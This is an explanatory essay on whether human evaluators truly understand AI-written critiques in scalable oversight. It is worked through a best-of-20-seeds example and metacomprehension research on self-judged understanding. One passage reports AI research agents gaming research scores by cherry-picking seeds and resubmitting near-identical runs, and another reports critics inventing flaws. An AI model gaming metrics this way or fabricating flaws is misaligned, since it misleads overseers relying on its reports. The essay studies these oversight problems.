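# How well people judge their own understanding, and how to test whether an evaluator understood a critique

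## What is the difference between understanding a critique and accepting it?

Scalable oversight research looks for ways to help people supervise AI systems that may be better than they are at most of the skills a task calls for. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave this standard definition of the problem in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The problem matters because developers train AI systems partly on human ratings. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if raters don't check outputs carefully, a model can learn to produce answers that look good to them but have systematic flaws. The volume of AI output makes careful checking harder. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite company reports that AI now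 writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They expect the amount of output to exceed what people can review long before any of it is too hard for an expert to understand.

One proposed remedy is to have an AI write critiques. A critique claims that a piece of work has a particular flaw and explains why. The evaluator is the person who judges the work and decides whether the critique is right. The case for critiques rests on the assumption, stated by Saunders and colleagues, that checking a flaw someone else has pointed out should be easier than finding it. Their evaluators found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. The approach is still mostly experimental, and Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

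How far the asymmetry holds depends on the flaw. Some of the test tasks that Saunders and colleagues built were as simple as adding two six-digit numbers, where the critique names a wrong digit and gives the right one. Anybody can redo the sum, and there is hardly anything to understand. A critique of a research result usually combines a fact about what someone did with a claim that this fact undermines the conclusion. An evaluator can look up the fact but not its link to the conclusion, which they either see for themselves or take on trust.

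Here, accepting a critique means agreeing with it, whether or not one understands it. An evaluator who follows the critique's reasoning and one who only trusts the critic will both record that they agree.

### The best of twenty runs

Suppose an AI system develops a new method for training a classifier and reports that the method beats the baseline, the standard method used for comparison, by 1.9 percentage points on a test set. An AI critic objects that the system ran the new method 20 times and reported the best test score, but ran the baseline only once.

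Training involves chance, for instance in the order the model sees its data. Researchers control this with a number called a random seed, and runs with different seeds give somewhat different scores. Suppose the new method is no better than the baseline, so that every run of either has the same true accuracy, and the scores vary independently around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The baseline's single score is then as likely to fall above the true accuracy as below it, and on average equals it.

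The best of 20 scores is not right on average. Write Φ(x) for the chance that one run lands no more than x points above the true accuracy. The chance that all 20 stay below that line is Φ(x) multiplied by itself 20 times, Φ(x)²⁰. A single run lands more than 1.87 points too high only about 3% of the time, but at least one of 20 does so about 46% of the time. Averaged over all the possibilities, the best of 20 comes out about 1.87 points above the true accuracy. (The figure is 1.16 points for the best of 5 and 1.54 for the best of 10, so it grows ever more slowly with extra runs.)

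Two equally good methods compared in this lopsided way would therefore differ by 1.87 points on average. The AI system reported a gap of 1.9, and just under half of such comparisons would produce a gap at least that large. Selection alone explains the result, so the reported comparison gives no reason to think the new method is better, though it doesn't prove the method useless.

The numbers are realistic. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, puts the typical improvement in that field at 1 to 3% and notes that many reported gains fall within one standard deviation of the noise between runs. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the flaw's effect on 2,047 tabular datasets. Reporting the best of ten seeds raised the AUC, a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, by 0.045 on average, and raised it on 92% of the datasets.

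AI research agents also do this without being prompted to cheat. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues list repeated cherry-picking of random seeds among the ways their Claude-based agents gamed a research score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post from Arcadia Impact's alignment team, describes an agent that decided its metric was mostly noise and then made at least ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky one. The human researcher at first reported that this run went well.

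### Understanding a critique and knowing whether it is correct

An evaluator can understand a critique that is wrong about the work, or fail to understand one that is correct. People tend to confuse understanding a critique with the critique being correct, because one that makes sense feels true. Depending on whether the critique is understood and whether it is correct, there are four possible situations, and each can go wrong in a different way.

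Designers of oversight methods hope that evaluators will understand correct critiques, and an evaluator who does will usually reach a sound verdict but can still go wrong by deferring to the AI system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) warn in *Confirmation bias* that evaluators are more likely to defer inappropriately to an AI system when they believe it knows more than they do. An evaluator who has seen the problem with the best of 20 runs may therefore drop the objection after a confident reply from the system that did the work.

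An evaluator who rejects a correct critique without understanding it lets a real flaw through with human approval. One who accepts it without understanding it gets the right answer this time but does not know how much the flaw matters. If the reported gap had been 6 points instead of 1.9, selection alone could not have produced it, and about 4 points of real improvement would probably remain. Someone who has learned only that picking the best run is bad would throw out the 6-point result along with the 1.9-point one.

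A wrong critique does less harm to an evaluator who understands it. Suppose the system did run its method 20 times but reported the average, and the critic misread the log. An evaluator who knows why reporting the best run inflates a score also knows to check which number was reported, and loses only the time this takes. But an evaluator who skips the check may too easily believe that the system made the mistake, because they see clearly how it would produce the result.

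The worst combination is a wrong critique that the evaluator does not understand, because an invented flaw can then affect the verdict unchecked. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that their AI critics reported nonexistent bugs more often than human reviewers did, and noted that such reports could mislead people into mistakes they might otherwise have avoided. They also expected the contractors who rated critiques to struggle with obscure claims, which is one reason they had contractors plant known bugs in the code and describe them. Outside an experiment, nobody supplies that description. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still gives invented problems as the reason critics remain imperfect aids. If the verdicts are used in training, good work loses reward and the critic may be rewarded for inventing flaws.

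People act on a doctor's diagnosis without being able to reconstruct it, and an evaluator who accepted every critique from a critic with 95% accuracy would be right 95% of the time without understanding any of them. Bodkin and colleagues call the approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless". That seems too strong for a single verdict, since a flaw removed on trust is still gone, but it is a much better description of what the evaluator contributes. An evaluator who always defers is only as accurate as the critic, and would keep deferring if the critic became less accurate. Scalable oversight exists because nobody yet knows how far to trust the AI systems involved, including the critic, and a person who passes on the critic's opinion provides no independent evidence about that.

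### Three levels of understanding a text

Psychologists who study reading distinguish repeating a text from understanding it. The most influential account is Walter Kintsch's, and *Comprehension*, by Kintsch and Rawson, sets out its levels. The lowest level is the surface, the actual words and phrases. Graesser and Zwaan note that readers usually keep the exact wording of only the clause they are reading. The next level is the textbase, the meaning the text states, represented as a network of connected ideas without the particular wording. The highest level is the situation model, which combines what the text describes with what the reader already knows. Gernsbacher quotes the original 1983 formulation by van Dijk and Kintsch, in which the situation model represents the events, actions and persons "a text is about".

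Kintsch and Rawson illustrate the levels with two sentences from a lesson on the heart. Blood flows down from one pair of heart chambers, the atria, to the other pair, the ventricles, through holes in the walls that divide them. These holes are called valves because each opens only one way, like a trapdoor. A reader with only a textbase can repeat this by rote and even say correctly that the passage was about valves, but could not draw correct inferences about how the heart works. Those inferences require a picture of the heart with its chambers in the right places, which the reader has to bring from memory because the two sentences don't provide it. Kintsch and Rawson don't claim that the mind stores the levels separately, so it is safer to think of a situation model as something a reader can have in part.

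Kintsch developed this account for ordinary texts, and applying it to critiques of AI work goes beyond his evidence, though the step seems small because a critique is a short explanatory text. For the critique in the example, the surface is the wording, perhaps "cherry-picked the best of 20 seeds". The textbase contains the facts that the system ran its method 20 times, reported the top score and ran the baseline once, and the claim that the gap is inflated because of this. The "because" is part of the textbase, as it is in Kintsch and Rawson's diagram of the heart passage. An evaluator can therefore remember a causal claim accurately and restate it in new words without knowing how the cause produces the effect.

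An evaluator with a situation model of the same critique pictures 20 scores scattered around one centre, with the reported score at the far right edge and the baseline's score as one more draw from the same scatter. The critique doesn't state all of this, so the evaluator has to know already that the same method scores differently from run to run, and that the differences can be as large as the improvements researchers report.

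Understanding a flaw means having a situation model of it. An evaluator with such a model knows why something is a flaw, what it changes and when it would not be one. In the example, it is a flaw because the highest of many noisy scores tends to lie above the true value. The flaw leaves the order of the two methods uncertain but does not reverse it. It would hardly matter if the scores varied less. With a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best of 20 would be only about 0.19 points too high, and the 1.9-point gap would stand. In Roth's datasets, the gain from picking seeds had likewise vanished by about 5,000 rows. The flaw would also disappear if the system had chosen its best run on separate data and then scored only that run on the test set.

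### Two evaluators who accept the same critique

Alice and Bob both read the critique and accept it. Alice can repeat that the researchers picked the best run, while Bob can explain why picking the best run inflates the score. Their verdicts are the same, so the difference shows only when something about the case changes.

Suppose the AI system replies that anyone using the method would keep the best of the 20 models anyway, so the best score is the fair one to report. The reply sounds reasonable, and Alice has no answer to it. Bob points out that the example assumes all 20 models are equally accurate, so the winner was lucky on this test set. On new data it would do no better, on average, than the other 19.

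The system might also run its method another 20 times and find that the best run again beats the baseline's score by 1.9 points. Alice takes this as a successful replication and withdraws her objection. Bob expected this result, because the best of 20 new runs should again score about 1.87 points above the method's average by luck alone. He would be satisfied by the average of all the runs, ideally compared with a baseline that was also run more than once, since a single baseline score can easily be off by a point.

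Alice can also go wrong in the other direction. If she reads a different report that gives the average of 20 runs of its method, she may well object to the 20 runs, even though they are the best thing about the report.

What she remembers of the critique is true, and it is the part most people would quote, so she hasn't been careless. If asked whether she understood it, she would probably say yes and mean it.

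## How accurately do people judge how well they understood a text?

Psychologists have spent four decades testing whether people who say they understood a text, as Alice did, can be trusted. They call a person's judgement of how well they understood a text metacomprehension. They mostly tested students reading short factual passages, and none of the participants judged AI critiques. Applying the results to an evaluator therefore means assuming that people read a critique much as they read a textbook.

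### The standard experiment

Most later researchers followed the method of Maki and Berry (1984) and Glenberg and Epstein (1985). Participants read several texts, usually on different topics, and predict how well they will do on a test of each one. They then take the tests, and the researchers compare each person's predictions with that person's own scores.

According to Matuschak's notes on Glenberg and Epstein's *Calibration of comprehension*, students read 15 passages and took tests only after finishing all of them. One group judged how well they understood each passage right after reading it, and the other group judged later.

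In a smaller, recent version from the University of Illinois at Chicago, students read six texts of about 800 words, predicted how many of five multiple-choice questions they would get right on each, and then answered the questions. No text stated the answers outright, so the students had to connect ideas or apply them to a new situation. Questions that ask only for stated details would measure the textbase, and readers can answer those without a situation model.

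### Bias and gamma

Suppose a reader predicts scores out of 10 for five texts and then takes the tests.

| Text | Predicted score | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 8 |
| E | 5 | 3 |

The simplest measure is bias, the average predicted score minus the average actual score. Here it is 7 − 5.4 = +1.6, so the reader was overconfident by 1.6 points. A negative bias would mean underconfidence.

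Relative accuracy is how well a person's judgements separate the texts they understood better from those they understood worse. Researchers most often measure it with gamma, a rank correlation that runs from -1 to +1. To compute gamma, take every possible pair of texts. A pair is concordant if the text with the higher prediction also got the higher score, and discordant if it got the lower one. Pairs with a tie in either column don't count. Then

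gamma = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant).

Five texts make ten pairs. A and C are concordant because the reader expected to do better on A and did, scoring 5 on A and 4 on C. Four pairs are discordant: A and B, A and D, B and D, and C and D. The other six are concordant, so gamma is (6 − 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.2.

Adding 1 to gamma and dividing by 2 gives the proportion of untied pairs that are concordant. This is the chance that, for two texts without a tie, the reader did better on the test for the one they rated higher. A gamma of 0 means a 50% chance, 0.2 means 60%, and 1 means the reader always gets the order right.

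A reader can do well on bias and badly on gamma, or the reverse. If the same reader had predicted 1.6 points less for every text, the bias would disappear and gamma would still be 0.2. A reader who predicted 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 and scored 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 would have a perfect gamma of 1 and a bias of +3. Overconfidence leads an evaluator to skip rereading critiques that need a second look, and low relative accuracy leads them to reread the wrong ones.

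Some people have no gamma because they make the same prediction for every text, which makes every pair a tie. In one of the Chicago experiments, the researchers had to leave out 18 of 178 students for this reason. Likewise, if an evaluator reports having understood every critique, their reports contain no information about which one to explain again.

### The average reader

Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, pooled 145 groups of readers from 94 studies. They found an average correlation of +0.24 between judged and actual comprehension, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.26. Studies in this field report either gamma or the Pearson correlation. A gamma of 0.24 means that a reader correctly picks the better understood of two texts 62% of the time, while a Pearson correlation of 0.24 between two normally distributed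 variables means about 58%.

Reviews from the 1990s onwards had already put the average between 0.20 and 0.30. In *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) still give 0.25 to 0.27 as typical. In *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension*, a second large meta-analysis, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe learners as "strikingly poor" at monitoring their comprehension. Some studies of children have found gammas of zero or lower, according to *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension*.

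People also tend to be overconfident. In the two Chicago experiments, all four groups of students overestimated their scores on average, and between 62% and 75% of the students in each group overestimated their own.

The correlation is positive, so self-reports have some value. But suppose an evaluator has two critiques and time to ask an expert about one of them. If the average for ordinary texts holds for critiques, the one they feel less sure about will be the one they understood less well about 6 times in 10, compared with 5 times in 10 for a coin toss.

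### Missing a contradiction in plain sight

A weak correlation could still mean that readers miss only fine points. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) tested something much more basic, whether readers notice that a text contradicts itself.

They wrote short texts in which the last sentence contradicted the one before it. One text, on American politics, reported that people often switched parties and preferred candidates. In the normal version, the next sentence said that confusion among citizens might explain these "erratic changes" in opinion. In one of the contradictory versions, it said that confusion might explain "this stability" in opinion.

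The 94 psychology students in the experiment worked under favorable conditions. The researchers told them that the texts could contain contradictions and that finding them was part of the task. An experimenter explained the two contradictions in a practice text. The students worked at their own pace with the whole text in front of them. When they found a contradiction, they wrote down the numbers of the two sentences and what was wrong. They then rated how well they had understood the text, from 1 (very little) to 4 (very well).

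Each student read two texts with a contradiction, which makes 188 readings. In 66 of them the student missed it, and in 45 of those 66, or 68%, the student still gave a rating of 3 or 4. When students did find the contradiction, they gave a 3 or 4 in 80% of cases. The rating therefore said little about whether a student had noticed that the text made no sense. (The comparison is a bit unfair to the ratings, since a student who has found a contradiction may reasonably say that the text is hard to understand.)

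Small changes to the text raised the share of readings in which a student both missed the contradiction and claimed good understanding from 6% in the easiest condition to 51% in the hardest. The share rose when two introductory paragraphs came before the critical one, and when the grammar of the last sentence presented the contradictory part as new information. A phrase like "this stability" refers to something the reader should already know, so the reader looks for it and finds the opposite. A new claim gives the reader no reason to look back. In the hardest condition, 29 of 47 students missed the contradiction, and 24 of the 29 gave a rating of 3 or 4.

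Readers did worse without a warning. In two unpublished pilot studies, the contradiction came near the end of a 1,600-word text and conflicted with a conclusion that readers had to draw for themselves. In the first pilot, 92% of readers were fairly or very certain that they had understood the passage, as were 95% in the second. The researchers interviewed the readers in the second pilot and found that none had noticed the contradiction without reporting it.

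In *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, a study of schoolchildren, even 12-year-olds judged many essays with obvious inconsistencies to be comprehensible. Poor memory doesn't seem to be the cause, since they could recall the inconsistent information when asked.

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as encountering an unfamiliar technical term. This assumption takes almost no effort and is often correct, but it means that readers may feel they have understood a text only because they noticed no problem.

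An evaluator can miss a contradiction in a wrong critique in the same way. For example, a critic might claim that the system reported its best run, but quote as evidence a line of the log in which the reported figure is an average. The evaluator has everything needed to reject the critique, but if they read as the students did, they may take in both sentences and report that the critique was clear. Telling evaluators to look for contradictions would probably help, but it would probably also lead them to report some that aren't there. The students in the 1982 experiment reported contradictions in 17% of the one-paragraph texts that had none, and in 30% of the three-paragraph ones.

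### What people base their judgement on

The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) describes growing evidence that feelings of comprehension are often inferences rather than direct reflections of how much people know. The cue-utilisation account, the usual explanation of low relative accuracy, builds on this idea. It holds that people cannot inspect their own understanding, so they estimate it from cues, and the estimate is only as good as the cues.

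Readers judge their understanding partly from cues that exist before they start reading, mainly their familiarity with the topic and interest in it. These cues don't depend on what the reader made of the particular text. Other cues come from reading it, such as how easy the sentences were to read or how many details the reader can recall afterwards. Judgements based on these cues are generally more accurate, although recalled details mostly reflect the textbase. In one experiment, most readers said they had based their predictions on how much of the text they could recall, but recall predicted their scores only when they had written a summary after a delay.

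Alice could go by this cue and feel sure for good reason, since she can recall what the critique states. But she lacks the picture of the scattered scores, which the critique never mentions, so nothing seems to be missing when she tries to recall the critique.

People also use effort as a cue to how well they understood. *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes*, a meta-analysis, found that the more effort people felt they had spent, the lower they rated their learning, with a coefficient of -0.19. But hard work doesn't necessarily mean poor learning. An evaluator who stops to work out why the best of 20 scores comes out too high may feel less certain than one who skimmed the critique.

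If familiarity is one of the main cues people use to judge their understanding, experts may misjudge theirs, because everything in their field looks familiar. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein gave 16 texts on physics and music theory to students who had taken very different amounts of coursework in the two subjects. The more expertise students had in a subject, the less closely their confidence matched their results on the texts in that subject. When the two subjects were compared, however, their confidence matched their results well. Both findings are what one would expect if people go by familiarity, because a physics student can use it to predict better results in physics than in music, but not to identify which physics text they misread.

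*Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension* (Jee, Wiley and Griffin, 2006) notes that for almost 20 years people cited this as evidence that experts judge their understanding less accurately than novices do. That conclusion looks too strong. More recent studies of health texts by Sarah Chadwick at Lancaster University found no reliable effect of background knowledge in either direction. Expertise surely helps people understand a text, but these studies give no reason to think it helps them notice when they haven't.

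### Several texts on one topic

Most experiments make the reader's task easier than an evaluator's, because the texts are on unrelated topics. A typical set covers volcanoes, evolution, ice ages, antibiotics, intelligence testing and monetary policy. Guerrero, Griffin and Wiley, among others, have found that the correlations fall towards zero when all the texts come from one textbook or one long passage.

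The psychologists at the University of Illinois at Chicago tested whether overlap between topics lowers relative accuracy. In their first experiment, 160 students read six excerpts in the style of an introductory psychology textbook. One group read six on social psychology and closely related topics. The other group read three of these, plus one each on classical conditioning, language disorders after brain damage, and intelligence testing. The two groups had similar test scores, made similar predictions and were about equally overconfident. But relative accuracy was at its usual level in the mixed group, while in the group with related texts it was significantly lower and not reliably different from zero.

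A second experiment, with 203 students, compared six excerpts from one biology textbook with six texts on unrelated scientific topics. Average gamma for the biology texts was 0.10, which means that students correctly judged which of two texts they had understood better about 55% of the time. The biology texts were harder, but accuracy still differed between the two sets after the researchers adjusted for that. Asking for a judgement right after each text, so that students couldn't confuse the texts, didn't improve accuracy.

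The researchers think readers mix up similar texts. The cue-utilisation account suggests another reason why such texts are hard to rank. Someone who knows some biology finds all six about equally familiar, so they cannot use familiarity to rank them.

Critiques of one piece of work overlap even more than chapters of one textbook do. In the classifier example, the critic might add three objections to the one about the best of 20 runs:

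- The system tuned the settings of its own method and left the baseline's at their defaults.
- It decided when to stop training by looking at the test set.
- Some of the test examples also appear in the training data.

All four critiques are about the same comparison, use the same few terms and have the same conclusion, that the reported gap is too large. Bob understands the first one. He may only partly understand the one about when to stop training, and he may not notice, because it sounds so much like the others.

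This undermines the otherwise sensible plan of having evaluators mark the critiques they did not follow, so that an expert explains only those. If the biology result carried over, an evaluator choosing which of two critiques to mark would be right 55% of the time. The true figure could well be different, because critiques are much shorter than textbook excerpts and evaluators can usually reread them while judging. But the meta-analysis's 62% is probably too high here, since most of its studies used unrelated texts.

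### Reader panels for health information

Some institutions already rely on people's judgements of their own comprehension. Before a British hospital publishes a leaflet, it may send the draft to a reader panel, a group of volunteers who say how well they think people will understand it. In the doctoral thesis *Metacomprehension Accuracy of Health-Related Information*, Chadwick (2023) examined whether such judgements are accurate enough to rely on.

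Across three experiments with health texts, people's judgements of how well they understood a text were, on average, positively but weakly related to their test scores. The judgements predicted answers about a text's central ideas no better than answers about its minor ones. This is a problem for people who run panels, because they need to know whether patients will grasp the essential points. Chadwick concludes that panel judgements have some predictive value but give "little insight into whether critical elements of the documents are sufficiently understood".

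Readers' judgements predicted their test results better when they rated how well they understood a specific idea in the text rather than the whole text. This suggests asking evaluators about a specific point in a critique, for example whether they understood why reporting the best of 20 runs overstates a method's accuracy, rather than whether they understood the critique. The narrower question probably makes people try to recall the reason and notice if they can't. Some activities, such as writing a summary after a delay, seem to make judgements more accurate in a similar way, by giving people a better cue to how well they understood.

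### Could noisy tests explain the low correlations?

A five-question comprehension test measures understanding imprecisely, because someone who understood the text perfectly may misread a question and someone who understood nothing may guess two answers correctly. Even a reader who judged their own comprehension perfectly could not predict these accidents, so part of the gap between predicted and actual scores must come from the tests.

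A standard formula in psychological testing shows how large this part could be. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the reliabilities of the test and the predictions. Reliability is the share of variation in a measure that is not due to chance. If the predictions were perfectly reliable and the tests had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.24 would imply a true correlation of 0.34. If both had a reliability of 0.5, the true correlation would be 0.48.

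Reliabilities this low do occur. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), 349 non-experts answered nine questions about a rule for making fair decisions. Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability, was only 0.38. The researchers had to remove the questions that fitted badly with the rest before using the scores.

So people are probably somewhat better at judging their comprehension than the raw figures suggest. But noise alone cannot explain the low correlations, because some readers do much better under similar conditions. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* cites an experiment in which adults who wrote down a few keywords some time after reading reached a gamma of about 0.70, compared with the usual 0.27. That is among the best results in the field, and the average gain from such exercises is smaller. For noise to reduce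 a true correlation of 0.70 to an observed 0.24, the two reliabilities would have to multiply to about 0.12, which would make the tests nearly worthless. The Chicago experiments also suggest that noise is not the only cause. Relative accuracy differed between their two sets of texts, even though the tests were equally long and individual students' scores varied about as much from text to text in both sets.

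The fairness study offers a further clue, from a topic close to AI oversight. After the researchers removed the weak questions, people who said they had applied the rule scored higher on the test, but people who said they had understood it did not. The test was therefore good enough to detect a link with one of these self-reports. This evidence is weaker than the rest because an earlier study by the same team did find a link between claimed and tested understanding. The fairness study also compared different people rather than one person's understanding of different texts.

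The best reply comes from Chadwick, who shared the critics' doubts about earlier research. She used simulations to work out how many readers, texts and questions she needed for a precise estimate, and analysed individual answers instead of computing one correlation per reader. She still found only a weak relationship between how well readers thought they had understood a text and how well they answered questions about it.

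The small number of texts per person causes a different problem, which is that each person's gamma varies a lot by chance. With five texts and no ties, the scores can fall in 120 orders, and 49 give a gamma of 0.2 or more. Someone who made their predictions at random would therefore do at least as well as the reader in the worked example 41% of the time. These chance errors raise gamma as often as they lower it, so they don't lower the average over thousands of readers.

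It is very hard to tell which individuals judge their own understanding well, because gammas vary so much by chance. Someone who guesses at random on 15 critiques will get gammas that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.19, and with 50 critiques it is still about 0.10. An organisation would have to test each evaluator on dozens of critiques to learn whether their self-reports are informative, and until then it would have to rely on the test results anyway.

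## Why do people feel they understand explanations better than they do?

People misjudge some kinds of knowledge much more than others. Alice can easily check whether she remembers that the AI system ran its method 20 times, but it is harder to check whether she knows why this inflates the score. People in her position tend to assume they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they can explain how something works in more detail than they actually can. Researchers have mostly studied it with household devices, natural phenomena and public policies, so applying it to critiques of AI work goes beyond their evidence.

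### Rozenblit and Keil's experiments

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth in a 2002 paper with twelve studies. Participants first learned to rate how well they understood how something works, on a scale from 1 to 7. According to Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a 7 means having the equivalent of a perfectly detailed mental blueprint, and a 1 means having little more than a vague image. Wilson writes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that the training used a crossbow as its example and showed participants sample explanations at levels 1, 4 and 7.

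*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the illusion, sets out the rest of the procedure:

1. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, including can openers and zippers.
2. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, in which each step had to cause the next, and rated those items again.
3. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism. For a helicopter, such a question might be how it gets from hovering to flying forward.
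4. They read an expert's explanation and gave a final rating.

People rated their understanding lower after writing their explanations than before. Nobody had told them anything about zippers in between, so the only new information came from trying to explain one. But both ratings are self-reports, so the drop doesn't show that the second one was accurate. The question in the third step helps because an answer can be wrong regardless of what the person thinks of it.

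After reading the expert's explanation, participants rated their understanding higher again. Some of that increase was surely deserved, since they had just learned how the device works. But nobody then asked them to explain the device again or answer a second question, so their final rating was based on the same kind of feeling as their first rating, which had turned out to be too high.

An evaluator who has just read a good critique has been given the explanation they lacked, finds that it all makes sense, and has not yet tried to use it. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone has explained something to them. A better written critique may therefore improve the evaluator's understanding but also raise their confidence by more than the improvement justifies.

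### Why capital cities are different

Rozenblit and Keil found little or no drop in people's ratings of their own knowledge after they had to produce facts such as national capitals, procedures such as how to cook pasta, or the plots of films. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, also describe adults as much more accurate at judging these kinds of knowledge than at judging their grasp of explanations. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion is more than general overconfidence, because general overconfidence should have affected ratings for capitals too.

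One likely reason for the difference is that trying to recall a fact tests whether you know it. If you try to name the capital of Peru, you either come up with a name or you don't. It is much less clear when an explanation is complete. You can say that a zipper works because the slider pushes the teeth together, and feel that you have explained it, without having said why the teeth stay together after the slider has passed.

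People may also confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who tries to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker and asks how it works. They want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. If a researcher asks how well they understand the way the speaker works, they may rate how well they can operate it.

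The illusion is strongest when people can see the parts and work out an explanation on the spot. Someone holding a can opener can easily turn the handle, watch the wheel cut the lid and feel that they knew all along how it worked.

If Rozenblit and Keil's results carry over to critiques, Alice will be roughly accurate about whether she remembers what the system did, but too confident that she knows why it matters. Having the critique on the screen while she judges her understanding may add to her overconfidence. She can follow its steps, as she might follow the parts of a can opener in front of her, and may mistake this for being able to supply the steps herself.

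### Does explaining something expose a specific gap?

The usual account is that ratings fall because explaining reveals specific gaps. Someone who tries to explain how a zipper works finds steps they can't fill in and lowers their rating for zippers. If this were the only reason, trying to explain a zipper should not change how well they think they understand snow.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments. In the first, 240 people recruited online rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. In the usual procedure, people only re-rate what they explained. Ratings fell for the explained device (t = 4.62) and for the other five (t = 10.53). The larger t value is stronger evidence of a drop, but it doesn't necessarily mean a larger drop, because averaging over five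 devices removes some of the noise. Meyers and colleagues caution against concluding that ratings fall more for devices people didn't explain.

Being asked the same question twice could itself lower people's ratings, because they have had more time to think or may take the repetition as a hint that they exaggerated the first time. To test for this, some of the 327 participants in the second experiment copied out a paragraph describing a room instead of explaining anything. The researchers also told everyone from the start that "understanding" meant being able to lay out the causal steps, so that the scale's meaning would not change partway through.

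The people who only copied text also lowered their ratings, by about half as much as those who explained a device. So about half of the explainers' drop did not come from explaining. For devices they had not explained, the explainers' ratings fell clearly more than the copiers' did (t = 3.53, p < 0.001). For the device they had explained, the difference was barely significant (t = 1.69, p = 0.046), and only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.09. This comparison is noisy because each person explained only one device, but the usual account depends on it most.

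In the third experiment, 264 people rated how well they understood a mixture of devices, natural phenomena and economic issues, such as how trade with China affects the average American. As before, explaining one item lowered ratings for the others, so people who explained a zipper became less sure that they understood snow. The explainers' ratings again fell more than the copiers' did.

Meyers and colleagues suggest two accounts that fit these results. People may have a separate illusion about each phenomenon, but generalise from one failed explanation to everything else they think they know. Or there may be no illusion specific to explanations, only general overconfidence that any hard task can reduce. They can't tell these accounts apart with their data, because nearly everything they asked about was the kind of thing the illusion is supposed to affect. They mention an unpublished study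 by Roeder and Nelson in which explaining how to boil an egg also lowered ratings for other things. Most people can explain that quite well, which suggests that ratings may fall even without a failed explanation.

Wilson criticises these experiments because participants gave all their second ratings on one page, which invites them to compare the items. In her own experiment, people rated twelve devices and explained six of them, and ratings fell even more for the six they had not explained. Roeder's dissertation had found a smaller drop for unexplained items. It is therefore quite well established that the drop extends to unexplained items, but not whether it is larger or smaller for them than for explained ones.

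The usual account still has some support. In Meyers and colleagues' third experiment, people who explained speedometers or snow then raised their ratings of how well they understood that item and lowered their ratings for everything else. A general loss of confidence can't explain the increase. Earlier work in Wilson's laboratory also found that the size of the drop in ratings depended on how complete the explanation seemed and how many causal links it contained. Most plausibly, people learn something from how each explanation went and also become more doubtful in general.

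This general doubt helps with only one of the two problems in an evaluator's self-assessment. If Alice tries to explain why the best of 20 runs is misleading and gets stuck, she may lower her ratings for all four critiques of the classifier, including any she did understand. This would reduce her bias (her average overconfidence) but not improve her gamma, which depends on how she ranks the critiques. Her ratings after the attempt are therefore a poor guide to which critique she needs to look at again. Her written explanation is better evidence, provided that someone reads it.

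The effect may not last either. When Wilson repeated the procedure with the same people a week later, explaining lowered their ratings again, by more than the first time.

### What people do after their confidence drops

Feeling less sure could make an evaluator more careful, but also more likely to defer. Meyers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs on economic issues, in which participants learned what either professional economists or members of the public thought. People who had first tried and failed to explain an issue moved further towards the economists' view than towards the public's. This also happened when they had tried to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off.

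Listening to economists about trade is usually sensible, but an evaluator who has just failed to explain a critique, and who regards the AI critic as an expert, may accept the critique even if it is wrong. Trying to explain it would then have made the verdict worse. Organisers could reduce this risk by asking for the verdict before the explanation, or by having evaluators who fail to explain the critique consult someone other than the critic. These experiments included neither remedy.

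Studies of political opinions are a further reason not to expect too much from lower confidence. In 2013, Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman reported that people who tried to explain how a policy works rated their understanding of it lower and then took less extreme positions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three close, preregistered replications, in which participants also reported understanding the policies less but did not take more moderate positions. Sloman and Vives returned in 2022 to the question of whether an illusion of understanding supports political extremism. The effect on political positions is best regarded as unsettled. An evaluator might similarly admit to not really following a critique and still keep the verdict based on it.

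### Borrowed knowledge

None of this explains why people's first ratings are so high. A popular answer is that people don't clearly separate what they know from what others around them know. Wilson's example is oxygen. Almost everybody knows that humans need it to live, but only a small fraction can explain why. Those who can and those who can't would both say they know it.

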